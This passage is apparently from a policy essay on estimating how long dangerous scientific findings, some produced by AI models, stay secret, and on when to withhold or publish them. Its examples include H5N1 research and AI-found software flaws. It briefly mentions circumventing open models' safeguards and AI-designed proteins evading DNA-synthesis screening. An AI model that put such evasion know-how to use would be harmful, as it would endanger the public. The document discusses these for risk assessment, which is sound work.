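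It would be very hard to tell from records which effect is stronger. Böhnstedt and colleagues report that studies of old-age mortality have given mixed results, partly because so few people reach the ages that matter. Those studies draw on large registers, whereas a custodian has only one finding. After the surge in discoveries of decade-old software flaws in 2026, a cautious custodian would count years without a reported rediscovery as evidence of a longer shelf life only if outsiders had access to models about as capable as today's during those years.

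Steady growth is a simplification, because a finding may go from impossible to easy on the day a new model is released. That sudden change is closer to the example of the rival that arrives after eight months than to a smooth curve.

### Common errors

A custodian who uses the rate for an average paper will usually overestimate how long a dangerous finding will stay secret, because such findings tend to answer questions that specialists already care about. If the true rate is 0.2 a year and the custodian uses 0.03, the estimated chance of losing the secret within two years is 6 per cent, but the true chance is 33 per cent. Over ten years, the custodian would expect 74 per cent of such findings to stay secret, when only 14 per cent would. The error matters little if a capable rival is a few months away, because the laboratory rate then hardly affects the result.

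A custodian who treats rival models as independent overstates the chance that at least one of them will be able to produce the finding. Suppose each of five companies has a 50 per cent chance of releasing, in eight months, a model that can produce it, and that the rate then rises by 2 if any of them succeeds. If the five chances were independent, the chance that at least one company succeeds would be 97 per cent, and the expected protected time over two years would be 1.14 years. If the models are so alike that all succeed or all fail, the chance is 50 per cent and the protected time is 1.53 years. Real models are somewhere in between. Similarity between the rival models and the custodian's own predictor, however, raises the chance that a rival will succeed.

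The last error is to quote a mean when the early risk matters more. If outsiders rediscover findings at a constant rate, they reach 63 per cent of them before the mean shelf life has passed. The mean can also barely change when the rival's arrival time is uncertain. If the rival in the earlier example is equally likely to arrive after four months or after twelve, the expected protected time is 1.10 years, almost the same as when it arrives after exactly eight. But the chance of losing the secret within the first eight months rises from 2 per cent to 26 per cent. A custodian who needs eight months to prepare a defence should consider that chance before the mean.

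## What the delay is worth

Eighteen months of secrecy are worth a great deal if a vaccine will be ready in a year, and much less if nobody knows how to make one. To decide whether to withhold a finding, a custodian needs to estimate, besides the expected protected time, the harm outsiders would do in each year that they had the finding and no defence existed, and the benefit publication would bring in that year.

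### The same finding at three rates

Suppose a finding would help doctors treat a common disease but would also help someone cause an epidemic. The numbers in this example are invented. Publishing the finding would save 60 lives a year through better treatment. Once outsiders have the finding, misuse would kill an average of 100 people a year, for example through a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000. The custodian will have a defence ready in two years whether or not it publishes, and misuse will do no further damage after that.

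If the custodian withholds the finding for two years, patients go without treatment that would have saved 120 lives, but secrecy saves 100 lives for each year that outsiders don't have the finding. The protected times below are those calculated earlier for a constant rediscovery rate.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Expected protected time out of 2 years | Lives saved by secrecy | Lives lost without treatment | Net effect of withholding |
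|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.94 years | 194 | 120 | 74 saved |
| 0.2 | 1.65 years | 165 | 120 | 45 saved |
| 2 | 0.49 years | 49 | 120 | 71 lost |

Withholding is the right choice at the two lower rediscovery rates but not at the highest. The break-even rate is about 0.56 per year, which corresponds to a 43 per cent chance of rediscovery within a year.

At the highest rate of rediscovery, withholding loses more lives than it saves only because the custodian stays silent for two years, although outsiders have the finding after about six months on average. If the custodian learned of the rediscovery at once and published then, each year of secrecy would lose 60 lives and save 100, so withholding would be worthwhile at any rate of rediscovery. A short shelf life is therefore a weaker reason to publish than it seems, because most of the deaths occur while patients wait for a finding that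 outsiders already have.

### If no defence is coming

Without a defence, misuse can continue indefinitely once outsiders have the finding, so secrecy only postpones it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent in each year that outsiders have the finding. Five years of secrecy then avoid a nearly 5 per cent chance of an attack during those years, but they reduce the chance of at least one attack within a century only from 63.4 to 61.5 per cent.

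Which of these figures matters depends on whether society would recover from an attack. If it would recover from each one, the lives saved in five years without attacks are a lasting gain. If a single attack would do permanent damage, a five-year delay makes little difference to the outcome, and its main value is the chance that someone thinks of a defence in the meantime.

The harm from withholding a finding also continues for as long as it is withheld. If a treatment would save 60 lives a year, suppressing it for twenty years means 1,200 deaths that it would have prevented, so it is worth a lot of effort to find a part of the result that would help doctors without helping attackers.

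Bostrom (2011) makes a related point about weapons research in *Information Hazards*. A country already far ahead of its enemies may gain nothing by pulling further ahead, because secrets may leak faster as the gap widens. It might be impossible to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, in which case faster research only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. A custodian with a scientific predictor and no defence in sight could apply this by not asking the follow-up questions, since each answer would be another secret to keep.

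### If the defenders need the finding

Secrecy sometimes delays the defence. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin. The researchers believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. That left very few groups able to work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than first reported and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Withholding the sequence had mostly delayed the correction of a mistake. A predictor's answer can also be wrong, and the fewer people who see it, the longer an error is likely to last.

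In 2001, an Australian group reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, because mousepox is related to smallpox. Others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. The paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox. The Australian government had argued for publishing it partly because another group might otherwise create something similar by accident.

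Secrecy can slow work on a defence enough to reverse the decision. Suppose a finding has no peaceful use and misuse again kills 100 people a year. If the custodian publishes, many laboratories will work on a defence and finish in two years, whereas the custodian's small group would need five. The custodian could instead bring in forty outside scientists under a promise of secrecy and finish in three. But if each of them adds 0.005 a year to the leak rate, together they add 0.2.

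| Rediscovery rate per year | Deaths if the custodian publishes | Deaths if the small group works alone | Deaths if forty scientists join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 200 | 36 | 83 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 184 | 125 |
| 2 | 200 | 450 | 255 |

The best choice differs in each row. When rediscovery is unlikely, the custodian should tell almost nobody. At the middle rate of rediscovery, it's worth accepting more leaks to get the defence sooner, and at the highest rate, secrecy leads to more deaths than publication does. If the finding also yielded a treatment that saved 60 lives a year, publishing would be best at all three rates, because patients would otherwise wait three or five years for it.

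### "Someone else will find it anyway"

People who want to publish a dangerous result, or to work on one, often argue that holding back is pointless because someone else will get there anyway. In its best version, the argument is that if rediscovery is certain and close, silence can't prevent misuse and only keeps treatments from patients, deprives defenders of a head start and leaves the public unaware of a danger that others may already know about. The Linux kernel's developers reason similarly when they treat AI-found flaws as public, though they can also fix the flaws.

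The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else would take the job. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa used the same excuse. Glover notes that it would also excuse a hired killer, since someone else would do the killing. Yet the argument is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

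A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this works. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a proper description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. Once that fact is included, asking the question leads to the same conclusion as before. Leaving such facts out can lead to terrible advice, such as telling one country to disarm alone during an armed standoff.

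Glover thinks the side effects of refusing are a more promising argument. The scientist who refuses might do useful research elsewhere, while the next applicant may have no such plans. A refusal on principle might also influence colleagues. Glover concedes that these effects won't always be reason enough to refuse, and imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of another job. A leading AI laboratory is in nearly the opposite position, because other laboratories will notice what it does. If laboratories start to publish dangerous results because they expect their rivals to, they make that expectation true. Glover calls this kind of feedback a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency.

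A more direct reply for a withheld finding is that the delay itself has value. Glover distinguishes all-or-nothing outcomes, such as winning an election, from harms that are a matter of degree. In one example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, to ease their consciences, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Whether outsiders ever get a finding is all or nothing, but how long they have it before a defence exists is a matter of degree. A custodian who publishes three months before a rival would have is therefore responsible for three months of extra exposure. If the exposure kills 100 people a year, that is 25 deaths, even if the rival was certain to publish.

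Who finds the result second also matters. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the only likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, publishing an easily found result gives them little, since they probably have it or soon will. If the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy result is risky, because many of them could never have found it. In the treatment example, withholding was a mistake at the highest rediscovery rate, but only if one rediscovery does as much harm as publication. If the second finder is a careful university group and the risk of misuse is only a fifth as high as after publication, withholding saves 170 lives instead of 49, compared with the 120 lost because of it. At that rediscovery rate, withholding is worthwhile as long as a rediscovery brings less than about half the risk of publication.

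Bostrom gives a reason to be careful even with published results. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and doesn't know which would work best, so drawing attention to a good one shortens the search even if it is already known. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. But clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

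Finally, people often assert, without checking, that someone else will find the result. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey greatly overestimated their rivals, and a custodian who would like to publish has a motive to do the same. The claim also omits the date of rediscovery, which could be three weeks or thirty years away. It does not always favour publication, either. Other researchers at the Australian mousepox group's institution argued that anyone could have predicted the result, and concluded that the group should not have done the experiment.

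### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams separately made the bird-flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Fouchier described the work at a conference in Malta in September, and the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

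The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no power to stop publication. The board voted unanimously against printing either paper in full, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) asked the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It also promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to get those details.

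Kawaoka objected in *Nature* the following month. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nature: Kawaoka authors commentary on flu research* summarises his argument that enough information was already public for someone to make such a virus. He argued that redaction would therefore not stop misuse, and would make legitimate scientists apply one by one for data they needed. This "someone else will" argument had better support than usual, since two teams already had results. But both were expert groups with well-equipped laboratories, so their success was weak evidence of what an unskilled attacker could do.

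Opinion then moved towards publication. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts that after a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for both papers to appear in full. In late March the board considered revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the data would damage international cooperation on flu.

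The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The two sides therefore disagreed about both the harm and the benefits, and it is impossible to tell from the vote which disagreement decided it.

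Practical problems also counted against secrecy. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction proved unworkable because no good international system existed for passing the details to those who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. NSABB still called for such a system in March. A custodian who hopes to share a finding with a few defenders should probably set up a way to do so before there is anything to share.

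*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, about four and a half months after the government's request. Nobody finished a vaccine or drug in that time, but the authors clarified their papers and the government issued its first general policy on funding research that others could misuse. Flu researchers had also agreed in January to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

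Unusually, the virus in this case might have acquired the same ability by natural evolution. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors" here. Secrecy can't slow the virus's evolution, but it can keep the people monitoring the virus from knowing what to look for. Under US rules issued in 2013, the government would fund experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible only if the resulting virus could also arise naturally. Epstein explains that otherwise the research would create a danger unlikely to exist without it, and any defence would be against the research itself. He criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the condition.

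The same reasoning applies to a predictor's findings. If others will soon find the result, a defence is urgent and publication may speed up its development. Otherwise, publication creates most of the danger the defence would guard against.

### Several holders

Once several laboratories have a finding, any one of them can publish it. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With ten laboratories it is 65 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

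The curse can arise even when no one is selfish or reckless. Each holder estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. The holder with the most favourable estimate then decides for everyone. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if the true value of publishing is below zero by one standard deviation of the holders' estimation errors, a single holder has a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake. With four holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent.

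Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In an earlier case, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that fission could lead to a bomb and decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

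Each rediscovery means more people know about a withheld finding, but it may still stay unpublished for some time. Suppose outsiders rediscover a finding at an average rate of two a year, and each sees the danger and has only a 10 per cent chance of publishing. The first rediscovery comes after six months on average, but the first publication comes after an average of five years. This extra delay depends on the finders recognising the danger. Those who see an ordinary result will publish it as soon as they can, and Lewis and colleagues note that funders increasingly require biologists to share data, while universities seldom give tenure for papers that researchers hold back.

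Holders can also coordinate. If the five holders agree to follow a majority vote, the chance of publication falls from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because three of them have to favour it. They can also defer to an existing body or create a new one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Like the flu researchers in 2012, the microbiologists belonged to a community whose members could find one another. Companies that have separately put the same question to their AI models may not know that others have asked it, and asking around would reveal the question.

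A holder who can't contact the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the holder assume everyone else with the finding has decided not to publish, and then ask whether publishing still looks right. In their model, a lone holder should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If there are two holders, each should publish only if their own estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if there are four, only if it is more than 1 standard deviation above.

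The 41 per cent figure assumes that the five holders judge independently. Holders who read the same evidence and consult the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five always made the same decision, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The curse can also favour secrecy. If a defence needs data from five laboratories and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the project has a 41 per cent chance of failing.

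Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, against their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to the others with access. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this history as a reason to welcome unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have been so strong that the curse was a useful correction.

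The objection is stronger for warnings than for dangerous methods. Ellsberg revealed that a war was going badly, which gave nobody a new weapon. A custodian who thinks the others are too secretive can wait and try to persuade them, but nobody can take back a method after publishing it.

### How often people use what they know

Most people who learn of a dangerous method never use it, so rediscovery does not always lead to misuse. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 1,061 software flaws that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for all flaws. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported from its Project Glasswing, 126 had become published entries, and attackers had exploited one.

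With only 14 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. The share will also rise as attackers exploit more of the flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the main AI search programmes started only in April and May. Among all the flaws whose exploitation came to light in that half-year, the median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, and many of the AI-found flaws had not been public that long.

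A custodian can't simply apply the 1.3 per cent to a finding in biology or chemistry. That share is low partly because attackers have thousands of software flaws to choose from and need only a few. The number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent from the previous half-year, but the number attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200, as in 2024 and 2025. Someone looking for a way to cause mass harm has far fewer options and is less likely to ignore a good one.

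Attackers might use a larger share of withheld findings than of the 1,061 published software flaws. Published flaws are less useful to attackers because they usually come with a fix, unlike biological findings. Many of the 1,061 are also minor, while a custodian withholds only results that look especially dangerous. But the share could also be much lower for withheld findings. Criminals can make money from software flaws with a computer and some skill, whereas few people want to start an epidemic, and most of those who do lack the laboratory and training.

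Even a very low share can justify secrecy if the damage is large enough. A 1.3 per cent chance of an attack that kills a million people is an expected loss of 13,000 lives. No software flaw in Garrity's count carried a comparable risk.

In the treatment example, withholding the finding for two years is worthwhile if misuse would kill more than about 62 people a year at the lowest rediscovery rate, 73 at the middle rate and 245 at the highest. The highest rate is nearly seventy times the lowest but raises the break-even point only fourfold, while a custodian's estimate of misuse could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Finding out who could carry out an attack, and what they would still need, may therefore be more useful than refining the estimate of when they will have the finding.

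## Noticing rediscovery and revising the estimate

An estimate of shelf life starts to go out of date immediately, because other groups publish, change topics or stop publishing, and developers keep releasing better models. A custodian that plans to withhold a finding for two years therefore has to keep checking whether anyone else has made the same discovery, without revealing what it is looking for.

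### Signs that someone else is close

An open publication of the same result is the strongest sign of rediscovery, and it ends the finding's shelf life. But the custodian has to check that the result really is the same. Weart describes a false alarm that helped to defeat Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939. Physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had seen neutrons that uranium gives off some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The news agency Science Service reported this in February, and in March it wrongly described the discovery of the true fission neutrons by Joliot's group in Paris as a confirmation of the Washington work. In April, Joliot's group told Szilard's friends that their proposal came too late, citing the February story as the reason.

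The custodian can also miss a rediscovery because the publication uses different words. It should search for anything that would make the same harm possible, including theses, patents and conference talks. It should run these searches on its own downloaded copy of the literature, because a list of search terms sent to an outside company could reveal the finding.

A near miss, in which someone publishes a neighbouring result without taking the last step, is weaker evidence but gives more warning. McMillan and Abelson's letter on the first step towards plutonium, for example, appeared 32 days before the date on von Weizsäcker's secret report. Whoever publishes a near miss may never take the last step, but has made it easier for every reader. A custodian who sees one should raise the estimated rediscovery rate at once and watch who cites the paper.

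When a group suddenly stops publishing, it may have found something it wants to hide. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov drew that conclusion about foreign research on fission. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, said that the complete lack of an American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The American physicist Herbert York recorded Golovin's remark, and JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes it.

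While serving in an air force unit after the German invasion, Flerov tried to catch up on the uranium literature. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject had disappeared from foreign journals, and inferred that the work was now secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to Kurchatov and to government leaders in 1941 and 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* adds that Kurchatov did not reply, that Flerov then wrote to Stalin, and that it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Flerov was right that the Americans were working on a bomb, but it is hard to say how much effect his letters had.

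Silence from a single group is much weaker evidence. Suppose that in any given year one group in ten stops publishing on a topic for ordinary reasons, such as a lost grant, and that half of the groups with a dangerous result stop publishing. A custodian who gave one group a 2 per cent chance of having the finding should raise that to about 9 per cent when the group goes quiet. Flerov had better evidence because a whole subject had vanished from the journals at once, and ordinary reasons rarely stop so many groups at the same time.

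Researchers can also read too much into a hint of secrecy. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret. He concluded that the Paris group was working on fission. He was right, but Weart found that Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when the telegram's addressee left Paris. Nobody knows what the telegram was about.

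Flerov's inference also shows that a laboratory can reveal it is withholding something by publishing less. Breit's committee let harmless fission papers through, but Flerov still noticed the gap from the Soviet Union. A laboratory that withholds a finding should keep publishing on the surrounding subject at roughly its usual pace, as far as it safely can.

The release of a more capable open-weight model is the weakest of these signs, because it doesn't show that anyone has asked the model the right question. But the custodian can't miss the release, and can examine the model directly.

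### Asking the question again

In a re-asking test, the custodian puts its original question to each new open-weight model on a machine with no network connection and records whether the model recovers the finding. The custodian should decide on the wording, the number of attempts and what counts as recovery before the first run, since it is tempting afterwards to count a vague answer as recovery. An outsider would usually have web access, so the test machine needs an offline copy of the relevant literature.

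The wording of the question matters most because it can reveal much of the answer. Penadés's group studied parasitic DNA found in many species of bacteria. An outsider might have asked how the same DNA gets into so many species, but asking whether it uses tails from viruses that infect other species would have given the answer away. The custodian can prepare several versions, from a newcomer's vague question to a specialist's precise one, and record how precise the question must be for the model to reach the answer.

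If an older model that always failed on the original question succeeds on a new version, the new wording contains a hint. Yes-or-no questions need decoys whose true answer is no, because a model that tends to agree with its user will seem to recover any finding.

If the model recovers the finding from a vague question, anyone who has the model and thinks to ask could get the same answer. This is a reason to raise the estimated rediscovery rate, but it doesn't prove that anyone has rediscovered the finding. The custodian should also check whether the model worked out the answer or learned it in training. If it learned the answer in training, the finding has already been published or leaked.

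A model's failure to reproduce a finding is weaker evidence than a success. If it fails all fifty attempts, the custodian can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 6 per cent, but only for that prompt and that amount of computing. Outsiders may be willing to spend far more. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a reduced version of the AES cipher, and each cost roughly $100,000. Fifty attempts at $20 each would cost a hundredth of that. The custodian should count refusals separately from failures, because outsiders can often get round an open model's safeguards.

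The test doesn't work for a competitor's closed model, because the custodian can't run that model in isolation. Instead, the custodian could ask it harmless questions of similar difficulty, drawn from results published after its training ended. If the closed model answers many questions that the best open model misses, the custodian should assume that the closed model might also recover the withheld finding.

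The test can itself leak the finding. The test file contains both the question and the answer, and every successful run leaves another copy of the answer in the machine's logs. Even a wrong answer may be dangerous in some other way. Only people who already know the finding should run the test and grade the results, and they should erase the outputs once they have recorded the scores.

### Proving an early date without revealing the finding

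Scientists who keep a result secret may lose the credit for it, which gives them a reason to publish. Szilard's group saw this in 1939 and proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish priority, while the journals delayed printing them. Breit later told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Under both plans, editors or reviewers still had to read the secret papers.

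A cryptographic commitment avoids that. The custodian runs the document through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash, and publishes only the hash. The same document always produces the same hash, changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to find a second document that matches it. When the custodian later releases the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the document existed, unaltered, when the hash was published.

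The method is weak if the document is easy to guess. If the document is a single sentence naming one of a million known chemicals, an outsider can hash all million versions and see which one matches. The custodian can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, and keeping the number with the document.

Anthropic publishes hashes as commitments to software flaws that its models have found but that it has not yet made public. *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed*, a report from the security tools vendor Sonatype, counts 14 hashes in April 2026, too few to prove Anthropic's claim at the time that it had found thousands of flaws. By 2 November, the ledger on Anthropic's disclosure page (Anthropic, 2026) had 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding's details.

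Anthropic reveals each finding in the ledger in stages. Until it notifies the software's maintainers, an entry contains only the hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the discovery date and its own assessment of the flaw's severity, along with those of any outside reviewers. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the agreed disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay on the list. Otherwise, a holder could commit to many conflicting guesses and later delete all but the correct one.

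The dates in the ledger are less useful as proof. Anthropic explains that "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date of the earliest public copy containing the hash. A custodian who may need to prove a date should place the hash somewhere it does not control, such as a newspaper or several independent archives.

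A software company can publish thousands of hashes without revealing much, since everyone knows that software has flaws. If a biology laboratory that had never published a hash released one, rivals would learn that it had something to hide and roughly when the laboratory found it. The laboratory could instead publish one hash every month covering all of its unpublished records, most of them harmless.

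### Review dates and release terms

Secrecy tends to continue by default when no date is set for reconsidering it, as it did for the American patent applications whose secrecy orders ran without review until 1979. The rediscovery rate suggests how often to review. To keep the chance of rediscovery between reviews to 10 per cent or less, the custodian should hold a review about every six months if the rate is 0.2 a year, and every 19 days if it is 2 a year. At 0.03 a year, the same rule allows three and a half years between reviews, which is too long when a new model could suddenly change the rate. Near misses and major open-weight releases should therefore prompt extra reviews.

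When a withheld finding reaches its review date, named people should have to decide again whether to release it and write down their reasons, but publication need not be automatic. For software flaws, Anthropic's policy gives the maker 90 days from the report, with a possible 45 more, before the details become public, according to Sonatype. Such a deadline pushes the maker to release a fix, although Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by 2 November. A deadline can't push anyone to invent a vaccine in the same way, so automatically publishing a biological finding could do great harm.

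One recent arrangement in biology has release terms but no release date. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper in *Science* reporting that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins enough to get past the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that the researchers worked confidentially with companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to improve the screening, and delayed publication until the improved version was widely in use.

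The paper's more sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers requesting access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The terms provide for declassification "when risks subside" and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

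The provision for a successor is worth copying because a secret may outlast the organisation that keeps it. The release condition is harder to apply, because Microsoft's account gives no date for checking whether the risks have subsided and no way to measure whether they have. Better design tools might let outsiders produce equivalent data themselves, and with permanent funding the restrictions could easily continue long after that. A custodian could copy the tiers and add a yearly check of whether outsiders can now reproduce the data in each one.

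### One estimate, revised twice

The custodian in the earlier example thinks that rediscovery rates of 0.03, 0.2 and 2 a year are equally likely, so at the start the finding has a 64 per cent chance of staying secret for a year.

The year passes and the custodian hears nothing. How much that is worth depends on how many rediscoveries it would have heard about. If *S* is the chance that nobody finds the result during the year, and *d* is the share of rediscoveries that the custodian would hear about by the end of it, then the chance that the finding is still secret after a silent year is

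*S* / (*S* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *d*)).

If *d* is 30 per cent, the silence raises the custodian's confidence by only eight percentage points, to 72 per cent. It lowers the probability of the highest rate from 33 to 28 per cent. If the custodian were certain to hear of every rediscovery, that probability would fall to 7 per cent.

Then a rival releases an open-weight model, and the custodian runs the re-asking test. If the model recovers the finding in several of fifty attempts, the custodian might add 1 a year to each of the three rates. If all fifty attempts fail, it might add 0.1, since someone could still succeed with a larger budget or a better question. All of these inputs are invented.

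| Stage | Still secret now | Still secret a year later | Expected protected time in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 64% | 9.3 months |
| After a silent year, hearing of 30% of rediscoveries | 72% | 61% | 7.9 months |
| After a silent year, hearing of every rediscovery | 100% | 85% | 11.0 months |
| New model recovers the finding (hearing of 30%) | 72% | 22% | 5.0 months |
| New model fails the test (hearing of 30%) | 72% | 55% | 7.5 months |

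The successful test does not change the 72 per cent, because it is evidence about what outsiders can do from now on, not what they did last year. But it cuts the chance of another full year of secrecy by almost two thirds. Even though nobody has reported a rediscovery, a custodian that needs twelve more months to finish a defence should now look for ways to finish sooner, such as bringing in more people.

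### Finders who stay silent

The main weakness of this monitoring is that it cannot detect a second finder who tells nobody. In the example, if the custodian would hear of only one rediscovery in ten, a year without such news would raise the chance of continued secrecy only from 64 to 67 per cent.

The share of rediscoveries that the custodian hears about also depends on who is searching. University groups that don't recognise the danger will usually publish, but often months after they have the result, so a few months without a publication is only weak evidence that they haven't found it. Groups that do recognise the danger may withhold the finding, as the custodian has. People who want to use it to do harm have the strongest reason to keep quiet, so the custodian is least likely to hear about their rediscoveries, even though these matter most.

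Commitments could eventually make it possible to count some of these silent finders. Once a finding is public, every laboratory that had committed to it could release its document and show when it had the result. GCHQ had no such commitment to release in 1997, so outsiders had to judge its claim from the agency's own papers. With enough of these releases, later custodians could measure the rate of silent rediscovery instead of guessing it.

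Laboratories would need a third party they all trust to find out whether others have made the same discovery and are also keeping it secret. Each could describe its withheld findings to an independent body, which would tell it only how many other laboratories had reported each one. That body would become an attractive target for theft, and it would miss secret weapons programmes and lone attackers, since they would not register their findings.
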